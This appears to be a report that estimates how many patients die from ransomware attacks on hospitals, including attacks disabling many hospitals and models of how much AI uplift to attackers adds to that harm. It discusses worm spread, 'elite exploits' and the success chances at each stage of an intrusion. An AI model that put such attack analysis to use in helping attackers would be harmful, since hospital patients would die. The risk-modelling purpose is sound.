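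Assigning each patient to one hospital avoids counting a death twice. Patients already in a hospital when the attack begins are counted at that hospital, wherever they die. Patients admitted later are counted at the first hospital that admits them, so someone whose ambulance is diverted to a neighbouring hospital is counted there. Deaths from delayed care then include only people who were not in a hospital when the attack began and were not admitted afterwards.

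The follow-up periods also must not overlap or leave a gap. If the count for the attacked hospital includes deaths up to 30 days after the attack, the count of later deaths should start on day 31. If the hospital's count includes only deaths in hospital, a patient who goes home and dies on day 12 would be missing from both counts.

The figures for severe attacks, Black patients and intensive care are already included in the total, so adding them would count the same deaths twice. The same is probably true of the San Diego cardiac arrests. The San Diego attack happened in May 2021, within the period the Minnesota team studied, so an average for neighbouring hospitals should already reflect some of its effects.

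### Deaths, life-years, injuries, hours or dollars

Deaths are the easiest unit to connect with the hospital studies, but counting them gives equal weight to a patient who loses twenty years of life and one who loses two weeks. Counting life-years corrects for this. If an attack kills two patients who would each have lived another five years, the loss is ten life-years. If both would have died within a month anyway, the loss is less than a fifth of a life-year. The doubt about 30-day mortality therefore matters even more when counting life-years than when counting deaths.

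A count of deaths leaves out serious injuries, such as the brain damage in three of the San Diego patients who survived a cardiac arrest outside hospital during the attack. California's law counts a serious injury the same as a death, which is simple but treats very different outcomes as equal. No study gives a number of serious injuries per attack.

Hours of ambulance diversion are available within days of an attack and need no statistical model. But they measure disruption, and nobody has worked out how many deaths are associated with each hour of diversion.

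Expressing deaths and injuries in dollars makes it possible to compare a hospital attack with a crime that only takes money. The usual conversion uses the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to lower their risk of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used that value for 2023 and updates it regularly, so later values are somewhat higher. It applies the same value at every age. For injuries, it uses a fraction of that value, from 10.5 percent for a serious injury to 59.3 percent for a critical one. If the three brain-damaged survivors in San Diego count as critical injuries, their harm comes to about $23 million, nearly as much as two deaths.

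The financial costs of an attack are also uncertain. The working paper's estimate of $1.5 million per hospital covers lost revenue but not investigations or legal fees. GBH's *Cyberattacks on health care are increasing* (2023) cites an IBM estimate of $10 million per incident, excluding any ransom. An attack on the University of Vermont's hospital network caused 28 days of disruption and more than $50 million in damage, according to Good Morning America.

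The table compares an average hospital attack, which causes two deaths and costs $10 million, with a hypothetical fraud that takes $50 million from several thousand people and kills nobody.

| Unit | Hospital attack | Fraud | Which ranks as worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2 | 0 | Attack |
| Life-years | 10, if each patient had five years left | 0 | Attack |
| Serious injuries | Unknown, probably above 0 | 0 | Probably the attack |
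| Hours of diversion | From none to several hundred | 0 | Attack, if it causes any diversion |
| Financial loss only | $10 million | $50 million | Fraud |
| Financial loss plus deaths at $13.2 million each | $36 million (range $14 million to $63 million) | $50 million | Fraud, unless the attack kills more than three people |

The fraud ranks first in the last row only because that row uses the middle estimate of deaths per attack. At four deaths per attack, the hospital attack would rank first. The comparison also assumes that fraud kills nobody, although the psychotherapy blackmail in Finland shows that a crime involving only data can contribute to a death.

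Laws and frameworks that set limits in both deaths and dollars imply a dollar value per death, even if no one chose it. California's limits of 50 people and $1 billion imply $20 million per person, fairly close to the Department of Transportation's figure of $13.2 million. On its lowest reading, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets limits of 2,000 people and $200 billion, or $100 million per person. At the Department's figure, 2,000 deaths come to $26 billion, so a purely financial attack would have to do more than seven times that much damage to count as severe.

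A harm limit for hospital attacks should be stated as a number of deaths, with injuries and financial losses listed separately. Converting deaths and injuries into dollars is useful for comparing hospital attacks with fraud, but the single total hides how uncertain the number of deaths is.

### Mistakes in converting the figures

The most damaging mistake is to apply the 34 to 38 percent increase to all of a hospital's deaths. This mistake is easy to make because Straw and colleagues describe the increase as occurring during system downtime.

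The 34 to 38 percent increase in the risk of death applies to the 37 or so Medicare patients in the hospital on the first day of an attack, so the correct figure is roughly half a death per hospital. An average attacked hospital had about 103 Medicare deaths in 2019, or 3.1 percent of 3,334 admissions. Applying the increase to all of those deaths would add 35 to 39 per hospital, about 75 times the correct figure. Applying it only to the deaths expected in a three-week recovery still adds about two, more than four times the correct figure.

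Readers can also easily mix figures from two versions of the research. Paubox's *Study ties hospital ransomware to 38% mortality increase* gives the published percentages alongside an estimate of 42 to 67 deaths, which it correctly labels as older. Dividing that death toll by the published effect would give 3,300 to 4,800 patients at risk, although both versions imply more than 5,400.

Counting every theft of patient data as a disruption inflates the number of attacks. Ransomware accounted for 11 percent of health data breaches in 2024, according to a Michigan State University study (2025). According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, 166 of 374 ransomware attacks on health care disrupted care, and 74 of the 374 hit hospitals.

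Suppose a country records 300 health data breaches in a year. Multiplying them all by the average of two deaths per hospital ransomware attack gives 600 deaths. If only 11 percent of the breaches involve ransomware and a fifth of those hit hospitals, there are about seven ransomware attacks on hospitals, and the estimate falls to roughly 13 deaths. The average of two includes hospital attacks that disrupted nothing, so an estimate that counts only disruptive attacks, about three quarters of those on hospitals, needs a higher average of about 2.7 deaths per attack.

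American averages may not hold in other countries. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that total admissions at infected English hospitals fell by about 6 percent. Patient volume at attacked American hospitals fell by 17 to 24 percent. If deaths rise with disruption, the American average for deaths per attack would be too high for an average hospital hit by WannaCry.

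The English mortality index gives the opposite result, but it can't be converted into deaths per attack either. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* associates WannaCry with an index 7.3 points higher in 2017. If 100 is the national average, as is usual for such indexes, that equals about 110 extra deaths a year at a hospital with 1,500 expected deaths. Such a hospital normally has about 29 deaths a week. To explain the whole difference, a one-week disruption would have to make that week's deaths nearly five times as high, so most of the difference must have another cause.

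An estimate for a hospital outside the United States is better based on its usual number of inpatients. If an attack raised the risk of death by 1.27 percentage points for each of 400 inpatients, about five more would die. That is probably too high because the American figure comes from older patients, and the estimate should be lower if many patients are young or the outage is short.

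## Attacks that disable many hospitals at once

An ordinary ransomware attack on a hospital organisation causes about two deaths, far below the limit of 50 deaths in California and New York law. A single incident would have to disable dozens of hospitals to pass that limit. At the average of about 0.9 deaths per attacked hospital, it would have to disable 56. If each attacked hospital lost its computers for three weeks, the estimate rises to about 1.4 deaths per hospital among patients who were there when the attack began, and 36 hospitals would be enough to pass the limit.

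Attackers have already reached many hospitals at once through software that spreads by itself, through a supplier that the hospitals shared, and through one organisation that ran them all.

### WannaCry in England

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from computer to computer, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each network separately. WannaCry, a ransomware worm, spread around the world on 12 May 2017 and infected 34 trusts in England's National Health Service. A trust is a public body that runs hospitals or other services, such as ambulances. The attack also disrupted dozens of other trusts because they shared systems with infected ones or disconnected as a precaution. Five of the infected trusts diverted ambulances. One of the five, Barts Health, runs one of London's main trauma centres.

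Ghafur and colleagues used national hospital records from April to June 2017. They compared infected trusts with uninfected ones using difference-in-differences, as the Minnesota team did, and adjusted for weekdays and public holidays.

| Infected trusts, week of the attack | Change per trust per day | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All admissions | −12.8 (about 6 percent) | −22.1 to −3.5 |
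| Emergency admissions | −4.8 (4 percent) | −7.1 to −2.6 |
| Planned admissions | −10.9 (9 percent) | −19.1 to −2.7 |
| Emergency department visits | −19.4 (6 percent) | −24.6 to −14.2 |
| Cancelled outpatient appointments | +59.7 (50 percent) | 41.4 to 78.0 |
| Deaths in the emergency department | 0 | −0.1 to 0.1 |

Almost all the missing planned admissions were for treatment that takes less than a day. The infected trusts cancelled about 13,500 outpatient appointments. Across the health service, the cancellations included at least 139 urgent appointments for patients with possible cancer.

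The WannaCry study in the last row counted deaths only in emergency departments, so it can't rule out that the attack killed patients on a ward, after they went home, or months later through a delayed diagnosis. The Minnesota team found its extra deaths on the wards.

The study could have missed some deaths even in emergency departments. Its totals imply that about 28 of the infected trusts had an emergency department. The top of the interval is an increase of 0.1 deaths a day at each of these trusts, which would come to about 20 deaths in the week. For England as a whole, the interval runs from 48 fewer deaths than normal to 27 more.

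As a rough estimate, applying the American figure of 0.9 deaths to each of 34 trusts suggests that WannaCry would have killed about 31 people. But admissions fell only about a third as much as patient numbers did at attacked American hospitals, so ten deaths is a more reasonable guess. Nearly all of them would have been on wards, which the study didn't cover. The study is good evidence against a large rise in emergency department deaths, but it can't show whether the total was zero or ten.

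England was also lucky that the attack ended quickly. WannaCry had a kill switch that stopped it from encrypting files if a certain web address existed, and a security researcher registered that address the same evening. By then the worm had infected about 230,000 computers worldwide in seven hours, and the number was doubling roughly every 1.2 hours, according to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026). At that pace, infections would have grown tenfold in another four hours, although the spread would have slowed as people disconnected their machines and the worm ran out of new ones to infect.

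Microsoft had also released a patch for the flaw about two months earlier. No machine would have been patched against a worm that used an unknown flaw. NotPetya, a destructive worm that Russia released against Ukraine the following month, did far more damage inside individual hospitals. Halstead and Righetti cite a group of Ukrainian hospitals that lost virtually all their Windows computers, and an American hospital network where the worm infected every Windows computer.

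### Suppliers that many hospitals share

The danger of an attack on a supplier depends on what the supplier does. In February 2024, ransomware hit Change Healthcare, which handles billing and payments for hospitals across the United States. The head of its parent company, UnitedHealth, told Congress that Change had immediately disconnected from other systems to stop the attack from spreading (Fortune, 2024).

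A hospital that loses its billing service can still use its scanners and patient records. The estimate of 0.9 deaths per hospital comes from attacks on hospitals' own systems, so it doesn't apply to the loss of a billing service. Multiplying it by all 4,500 or so American general hospitals would give about 4,000 deaths, and there is no evidence of a death toll close to that. Some patients may have been harmed because a pharmacy couldn't process a prescription or a small hospital ran short of cash, but such harm would be slow and hard to count.

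An attack on a supplier of medical records software could be much deadlier. The Dutch company ChipSoft makes the software that most hospitals in the Netherlands use for records, appointments, billing and images. Attackers hit the company in April 2026, and eleven hospitals took its software off their networks as a precaution, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Week That Showed the Cost of Concentration*. ChipSoft said someone might have had unauthorised access to data. If attackers had used the software to lock the hospitals' systems, most of the country's hospitals could have lost access to their records on the same day.

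Many attacks on suppliers only expose data. One of the largest American health care breaches reported in 2026 was at TriZetto, a billing company, and affected nearly 3.5 million people. HFMA, an association for health care finance managers, reports that hospitals' better backups have led more criminals to steal data and demand money without locking computers. This makes a deadly attack through a supplier somewhat less likely, because the hospitals keep working.

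### Ireland and Ascension

The Health Service Executive (HSE) provides public health care to Ireland's five million people. In May 2021 criminals used Conti ransomware to encrypt about 80 percent of the HSE's computer systems, and 31 of its 54 acute hospitals cancelled services ranging from surgery to radiotherapy, according to The Stack. The HSE detected the attack after the attackers had been in its network for 57 days, and took another 130 days to restore service. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) gives averages of 207 days for detection and 70 days for recovery, so the HSE detected the attack relatively early but took almost twice as long as usual to recover.

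Six days after the attack, the criminals posted a link to a key that unlocked the files. Without it, recovery would probably have taken "considerably longer", according to the official review quoted in The Irish Times' *Opening of email attachment led to HSE cyber attack, report finds*. The review also found that the attack would have been more serious if the criminals had tried to destroy data on a large scale or had targeted medical devices. Services that still used paper records coped best.

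At 1.4 deaths per hospital, an attack on 31 hospitals would cause about 43 deaths, just under the American limit. This is only an extrapolation from American data. Irish hospitals differ in size, and some of the 31 may have cancelled very little.

Ransomware hit Ascension, a Catholic health system with 140 hospitals in at least ten US states, on 8 May 2024. Staff lost access to the systems that coordinate nearly all patient care. A nurse in a newborn intensive care unit in Kansas nearly gave a baby the wrong dose of a narcotic because the paper record was confusing, according to KFF Health News' *Experts*. Ambulances soon bypassed several of the hospitals. Fortune reported that crews in Wichita took all their patients elsewhere, but only for about a day.

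At the average of 0.9 deaths per hospital, the attack on Ascension's 140 hospitals would have caused about 126 deaths. The statistical uncertainty in that average gives a range from about 20 to 250, so the toll could have been well over or well under the limit of 50. The Minnesota team's data end in 2021 and don't include this attack. The estimate also assumes that all 140 hospitals had as much disruption as the average attacked hospital, which may be wrong.

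### Does harm grow faster than the number of hospitals?

All these estimates assume that the number of deaths at each hospital doesn't depend on how many others are down. This may be wrong, most obviously because patients need somewhere else to go. In the San Diego attack that Dameff and colleagues studied, two nearby hospitals could still take more patients. If attackers had disabled those two as well, patients would have had fewer places to go.

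Suppose an attack disables a share *s* of a region's hospital capacity, and a share *d* of the patients at those hospitals go elsewhere. The load on the remaining hospitals then rises by:

extra load = d × s ÷ (1 − s)

If a fifth of the patients at attacked hospitals go elsewhere, an attack on 10 percent of the region's capacity adds about 2 percent to the load at the other hospitals. An attack on half the capacity adds 20 percent, and an attack on 80 percent adds 80 percent.

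If each patient's added risk is proportional to the extra load on their hospital, doubling the number of attacked hospitals roughly doubles the deaths from crowding. The other hospitals become more crowded, but there are fewer of them, so fewer patients are exposed to the crowding. Deaths rise faster than the number of attacked hospitals only if risk climbs steeply beyond some point, for example when intensive care is full and the next patient can't have a bed. That is plausible, but the San Diego and Minnesota studies don't show where that point is.

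The location of the disabled hospitals therefore matters as much as their number. If an attack disabled forty hospitals in forty cities, each would still have working hospitals nearby, but if all forty were in one region, there might be almost none. In England, WannaCry infected about one trust in six, and the rest absorbed the displaced patients without a noticeable rise in their total activity. Ghafur and colleagues estimate that emergency departments would have seen about 21,000 fewer visits that week if the worm had infected every trust, and they warn that nobody knows where those patients would have gone.

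Staff and equipment could also run short. A single hospital can hire outside specialists to rebuild its network, borrow laptops and bring in agency nurses, but forty hospitals hit at once would compete for the same people and machines. Some would have to wait, and a longer outage probably means more deaths. The HSE had more than 70,000 devices to deal with, and its staff made up for the missing systems during a recovery that lasted over four months in the middle of the pandemic. *A resilient workforce*, a study of the Irish response, calls this "an enormous burden".

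There are also good reasons to expect fewer deaths per hospital in a large attack:

- **Coordination.** The British government declared a major incident within three hours of learning about WannaCry, and news reports told patients which hospitals to avoid. In Ireland, the health service restored radiology, diagnostics, maternity and cancer care first. Private clinics were also of major importance to radiotherapy patients, according to *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy*.
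- **Shared repairs.** Once specialists know how to remove the malware from one hospital, they can use the same method at the others. The WannaCry kill switch worked everywhere at once.
- **Shallow disruption.** A worm infects whatever machines it can reach, while a gang that breaks into one hospital can spend weeks finding its most important systems. This may be part of the reason that admissions fell so little during WannaCry.
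- **Attention from the police.** Criminals who disable a whole country's hospitals have more reason to fear arrest than those who disable one. Halstead and Righetti point out that the gang behind Conficker, a worm that infected about ten million computers, never used it for a major attack because it had drawn too much attention.

Recovery may be slower when an attack disables many hospitals at once. The University of New Mexico had all its systems working again two days after its attack, but its hospitals were a single organisation that could get help from others.

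The best evidence on deaths in large attacks comes from the Minnesota team's check of its own results. When the team excluded the attacks on the Universal Health Services and Hackensack chains, the estimated effect on mortality fell only slightly. Patients in those two attacks therefore seem to have fared no better than patients in small ones, and perhaps a little worse. The difference is well within the range of chance, and neither attack hit more than 22 hospitals. The simplest assumption that fits is that the number of deaths per hospital stays the same however many hospitals an attack hits.

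### Forty hospitals for three weeks

Suppose a worm locks the computers of forty hospitals for three weeks. At a constant 1.4 deaths per hospital, the attack causes 40 × 1.4 = 56 deaths, just over the limit of 50. The uncertainty in the estimate for a single hospital gives a range of about 8 to 110 deaths.

If deaths per hospital are 1.5 times as high because neighbouring hospitals are full and repairs take longer, the total rises to 84. The multiplier of 1.5 is an assumption, as no study has measured it. If coordination and shared repairs instead halve the deaths, the total is 28.

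| Case | Deaths per hospital | Deaths at 40 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, at the rate for an average attack | 0.9 | 36 |
| Constant, three-week outage | 1.4 | 56 |
| Constant, three-week outage, including patients admitted later | 2 | 80 |
| Three-week outage, assumed multiplier of 1.5 | 2.1 | 84 |
| Three-week outage, assumed multiplier of 0.5 | 0.7 | 28 |

At 1.4 deaths per hospital, any multiplier above about 0.9 puts the total over 50 deaths. An attack of this size is therefore close to the legal limit even if harm doesn't accelerate. The number of deaths per hospital adds more uncertainty than the multiplier does, because the range for deaths per hospital spans more than a factor of ten.

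### A model of worms built with AI

AI could make such an attack more likely by helping more people build a worm. A report by Halstead and Righetti of GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance, estimates how much this would add to the economic damage from worms that encrypt or destroy data.

They argue that the hardest part of building a worm like WannaCry is developing what they call an elite exploit. Such an exploit breaks into a computer over the network without the victim clicking on anything, gives the attacker at least an administrator's control, and works on more than ten million machines. The people who built WannaCry and NotPetya didn't have to develop one, because a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked exploits made by the US National Security Agency.

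The model divides attackers into five groups. For each group, it estimates capability (the chance that a member could build a damaging worm within a year) and willingness (the chance that at least one member would release a worm if able to). The report compares its own estimates of willingness with those of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments.

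| Attackers | Estimated number | Capability without better AI | Willingness: authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million | About 0 | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Professional hackers working alone | 10,000 to 100,000 | About 0 | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Experienced criminal or terrorist groups | 100 to 1,000 | 0.1 to 5% | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 10 to 50 | 5 to 60% | 4% | 57% | 18% |
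| The most capable states | About 5 | 90 to 100% | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The people most willing to release a worm are currently unable to build one, which is why AI could make a large difference. Multiplying capability by willingness gives each group's chance of an attack in a year, *p*. The model then combines the groups:

chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

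The expected damage from the first major attack of the year is this chance multiplied by the damage from one worm. The model then repeats the calculation with higher capability and subtracts the first result to find the expected damage that AI adds.

Suppose, using round numbers from the paper's ranges, that states like North Korea have a capability of 30 percent and the most capable states 95 percent. Their chances of attacking in a given year are then 1.2 and 2.85 percent, which together give a 4 percent chance of a worm. The other groups add almost nothing. If AI raises the capability of lone professionals from zero to 10 percent, their chance of attacking becomes 8.5 percent, and the combined chance rises to about 12 percent. If a worm does $50 billion of damage, expected damage rises from about $2 billion to $6 billion a year.

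In the report's own scenario, an AI model enables a quarter of lone professionals to develop elite exploits within three months. The developer has published the model's weights, and there are no safeguards. Expected damage from the first major worm then rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41 percent in this scenario, about 3.5 times the estimate without better AI. The median superforecaster's estimate tripled to 15 percent.

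These results are very uncertain. Only eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered the first round of the survey, and only four experts answered the second. The median estimates of total damage from all worms, without better AI, were $10 billion and $15 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti find these estimates implausible, because worms have caused only about $1 billion in damage a year since 2009.

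The model may also underestimate what AI adds. It uses the capability of a typical member of each group, but one unusually skilled member is enough to release a worm, and there are tens of thousands of lone professionals. The authors say a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better.

Halstead and Righetti exclude harm to health from their model because economic damage is easier to quantify, and they don't say how much risk is acceptable. But economic damage is a poor guide to how many hospital patients die. They estimate that WannaCry cost $1 billion to $4 billion worldwide, and it may have killed about ten people in England. The attack on forty hospitals would kill about 56 people, but at $10 million per hospital it would cost $400 million, too little to count as large damage in their model.

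The same method can estimate deaths if the damage from a worm is stated as the number of people it kills. If every worm disabled forty hospitals for three weeks, each attack would kill more than fifty people. If AI raised the yearly chance of a worm from 4 to 12 percent, expected deaths would rise by about five a year, from about two to about seven.

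## Estimating how much harm AI adds

On middle estimates, ransomware attacks on American hospitals would have to rise by about 43 percent to cause 50 extra deaths a year. Nobody has established whether AI has caused a rise of that size. Most estimates of AI's contribution come from expert judgement and measure harm in dollars.

### The expected-harm formula

The expected harm from one kind of attack over a year is:

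expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The harm that AI adds is the difference between two such products, one for the year as it is and one for the same year without AI:

added harm = (attempts × chance × harm, with AI) − (attempts × chance × harm, without AI)

For hospital ransomware, an attempt starts when a criminal group tries to enter a particular hospital organisation's network. The number of attempts depends on how many groups there are and how many hospitals each one tries. AI could let less skilled people start attacking hospitals, and it could save existing groups time on tasks such as searching for vulnerable machines.

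The chance of success is the chance that the attackers get in, reach important systems and lock them before anyone stops them. The harm per success is the number of deaths per attack, about two on the main estimate. AI could increase this number by helping attackers find and destroy backups, which would make the outage longer.

Small increases in several factors multiply into a larger increase in harm. If AI raises the number of attempted attacks by 15 percent and their chance of success by 20 percent, successful attacks rise by 38 percent, because 1.15 × 1.20 = 1.38. If deaths per successful attack also rise by 10 percent, total deaths rise by 52 percent.

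Nobody can observe how many attacks there would have been in a given year without AI, and the previous year's count is a poor substitute. Suppose there are 440 attacks in each of two years. If police raids and better backups would have cut the second year's attacks to 350 in the absence of AI, then AI added 90 attacks even though the total stayed the same.

### How many hospitals ransomware hits in a year

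The main published counts cover health care as a whole, so the number for hospitals has to be estimated. Comparitech's *2025 ransomware roundup healthcare* (2026) lists 445 attacks on hospitals, clinics and other care providers worldwide in 2025, including 292 in the United States. Comparitech, a website that tracks ransomware, collects the claims that gangs post online and victims' public statements. It treats an attack as confirmed if the victim discloses ransomware, or acknowledges a cyberattack that matches a gang's claim. Only 155 of the 445 met that standard. The only evidence for each of the other 290 is a gang's claim, which may be false or may describe a real attack that the victim didn't disclose.

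The FBI counts complaints that victims send to its internet crime centre, but sources disagree on its latest figure. The American Hospital Association (2026) reports 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in health care and public health in 2025. TechTarget's *FBI IC3* gives 278 ransomware attacks and the same 182 breaches. Since 278 and 182 add up to 460, one of the two sources probably confused the ransomware count with the total. The lower figure fits better with other evidence, because health care had fewer than 258 ransomware complaints in 2024, according to the American Hospital Association (2025). A count of 460 would be a rise of more than 78 percent in a year when Comparitech found a slight fall in American attacks.

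*Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems* used reports of stolen patient data and found that breaches involving ransomware fell from 222 in 2021 to 61 in 2024. Comparitech's figures, however, imply about 295 attacks on American care providers in 2024, nearly five times as many. The lower count would miss any victim that reported a breach without mentioning ransomware.

In the Minnesota team's database, about 20 percent of attacks on American health care providers (74 of 374) hit hospitals, and nearly three quarters of the hospital attacks disrupted care. The table applies those shares to the 2025 counts.

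| Source for 2025 | US attacks on health care | Estimated attacks on hospitals | Estimated disruptive attacks on hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparitech, confirmed only | About 102 | 20 | 15 |
| FBI, as reported by TechTarget | 278 | 55 | 41 |
| Comparitech, all claims | 292 | 58 | 43 |
| FBI, as reported by the American Hospital Association | 460 | 91 | 68 |

The first row assumes that American victims confirm attacks as often as victims elsewhere. All four rows depend on a 20 percent share from 2016 to 2021, which may now be too high. Comparitech's *Q1 ransomware roundup* lists eight confirmed American attacks on care providers in the first three months of 2026. Only one, on the University of Mississippi Medical Center, clearly hit a hospital system. The other victims included two dental practices and a children's clinic. Eight attacks are too few to base a new share on.

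The middle estimate is 58 hospital attacks a year. Multiplying it by the average of two deaths per attack may overstate the harm, because that average comes from attacks that appeared in breach reports or the news, and some of the 58 may never have happened. Using only confirmed attacks avoids this problem but misses attacks that hospitals did not disclose.

### SaferAI's nine models

Counting attacks gives a baseline but doesn't show what AI adds to it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate AI's effect on each factor separately. The project came from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, and produced nine models of different attacks in December 2025. The method has six steps:

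1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a way of attacking. The nine range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per success. Then break the chance of success into the stages of an attack.
3. Estimate every factor without AI, using past cases and data from police, government agencies and security companies.
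4. Choose tests of AI ability that bear on the factors. The team used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve the test tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Draw many random values from each expert's ranges and multiply them, which gives a spread of possible totals.

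One scenario covers ransomware against firms with revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The attackers are groups of about ten people who rent their ransomware and break in through known software flaws. Without AI, the estimate is:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4 percent × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

This comes to 128 successful attacks. The figure of ten groups comes from a long chain of assumptions. The team started with 700 ransomware affiliates and assumed that about 200 were groups of this size. It then kept the 40 percent that attack firms of this size, the 40 percent of those that both steal and encrypt data, and the 29 percent of those that get in through software flaws. The team's plausible range is one to 40 groups.

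The 6.4 percent is also a product of the chances of success at each stage of the attack. These include a 60 percent chance of getting into the network, a 50 percent chance of running malicious code there and a 70 percent chance of gaining higher privileges, along with the chances for several later stages. Because every stage must succeed, help with just one can raise the overall chance. If AI raised the chance of running malicious code from 50 to 60 percent, the overall chance would rise from 6.4 to 7.7 percent, an increase of a fifth.

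The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the uplift in this scenario, and nine agreed. Each expert gave about 50 sets of estimates, one for each factor at each level of AI ability. A set consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons online and answered again. This process was so slow that the team used an AI model playing five kinds of expert for the other eight scenarios.

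The nine experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chances of success, partly because a probability can't go above 100 percent. Some argued that AI could increase the damage by leading to nastier ransomware that targets health care and threatens to harm patients. A counterargument was that small firms rarely divide up their networks, so an intruder with high privileges can already reach almost everything. If hospital networks are similar, AI may increase the number of attacks more than the deaths per attack.

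With the best AI of late 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained all of these increases. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause of change, partly because more attempts increase the risk that police detect the attacker.

Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms. The ransomware result matters here because attacked American hospitals, with average revenue of $361 million, are much bigger than the firms in the small-firm scenario. But it is weak evidence that AI does not help attackers against hospitals, because the AI estimator tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average even where the best guess hardly changed.

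The spread is enormous even within one scenario. The table shows yearly damage from ransomware against the smaller firms, using the AI-generated estimates.

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A model that solves the hardest tasks in both tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

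The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom. The most likely value nearly doubles between the two rows, but that change is small compared with the width of either range. The human experts estimated much larger increases than the AI estimator did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The first row is also out of date. The best model at the time solved 55 percent of the Cybench tasks, and models have improved so much since then that the second row is probably closer to the present.

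Murray and colleagues advise readers not to base decisions on the exact figures yet. They think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which stage of an attack to defend first. The models assume that attackers can use the AI without restriction and that defenders don't react, and both assumptions raise the estimates.

All nine models measure harm only in dollars. The team chose dollars for simplicity and acknowledges that cyberattacks can kill people. On this measure, an attack that kills two patients is as bad as one that kills nobody if both cost the same to clean up. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which describes the general method, allows the unit of harm to vary with the kind of risk. For hospitals, deaths per attack could replace damage per attack without changing the rest of the formula.

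### The same uplift in dollars and in deaths

The choice of unit has a large effect on how much uplift looks serious. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They wrote the report for GovAI so that developers would have a baseline for their thresholds. It reviews 27 earlier estimates, which ran from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions, and builds a new one from three parts:

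- about $200 billion that individuals lose directly, based on a survey of roughly 10,000 American adults
- about $200 billion in losses and repair costs for businesses and other organisations
- about $100 billion of spending on defence.

The second part starts from a British government survey in which 43 percent of businesses had a breach or attack within a year. About 16 percent of those suffered a bad outcome, and their worst incident cost an average of £8,260. Spread over all businesses, that is about $726 each. Lukosiute and colleagues use their own judgement to triple this figure to allow for other incidents, then scale it up to the whole British economy and the world. They leave out deaths, which they treat as one of several indirect costs that are hard to estimate.

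On this baseline, a 0.2 percent rise in cybercrime adds $1 billion a year, and a 20 percent rise adds $100 billion. Adding 50 hospital deaths a year would take a much larger percentage increase. With round numbers of 50 attacks a year and 2.5 deaths per attack, there are 125 deaths a year, so 50 more would be a 40 percent rise. With the middle values from the sources, 58 attacks and two deaths per attack, there are 116 deaths a year, so 50 more would be a 43 percent rise.

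The next table shows how much that result depends on the inputs. The lowest number of deaths per attack is based on the assumption that most of the patients who died would have died within the month anyway. The highest includes deaths among patients who arrived later and patients at neighbouring hospitals.

| Rise in attacks needed for 50 extra deaths a year | 0.3 deaths per attack | 2 deaths per attack | 5 deaths per attack |
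|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hospital attacks a year | 830% | 125% | 50% |
| 58 hospital attacks a year | 290% | 43% | 17% |
| 91 hospital attacks a year | 180% | 27% | 11% |

The estimate ranges from 11 to 830 percent, and uncertainty about deaths per attack accounts for more of that range than uncertainty about the number of attacks. Better data on whether patients die within 30 days would therefore narrow the estimate more than a better attack count would.

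Dollars look so much more sensitive than deaths mainly because the $500 billion covers every kind of cybercrime in the world, while the 116 deaths come from one kind of attack in one country. If AI raised all cybercrime by 43 percent, it would cause 50 more hospital deaths and cost about $215 billion more, passing a $1 billion limit long before the 50th death.

The order reverses if AI mainly helps people who attack hospitals. Twenty-five more hospital attacks, at $10 million each, would cost only $250 million but would kill about 50 patients. A developer that tracked only dollars could miss this harm.

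Lukosiute and colleagues accept that nobody could directly detect a small AI-driven rise in cybercrime, because the data are too incomplete. A rise from 58 hospital attacks a year to 83 would be easier to detect, since chance alone would typically move a yearly count of 58 by about eight. But yearly counts differ between sources by far more than 25 attacks, so the comparison works only within a single source that keeps the same method.

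### What trials and real attacks show about uplift

Trials can measure uplift without guesswork. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues gave 157 people hacking exercises between September 2025 and January 2026. A randomly chosen half had access to leading AI models. On the easiest complete attack, AI raised the share who finished by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. For complete attacks in general, the differences between the groups with and without AI were small enough that they could be due to chance.

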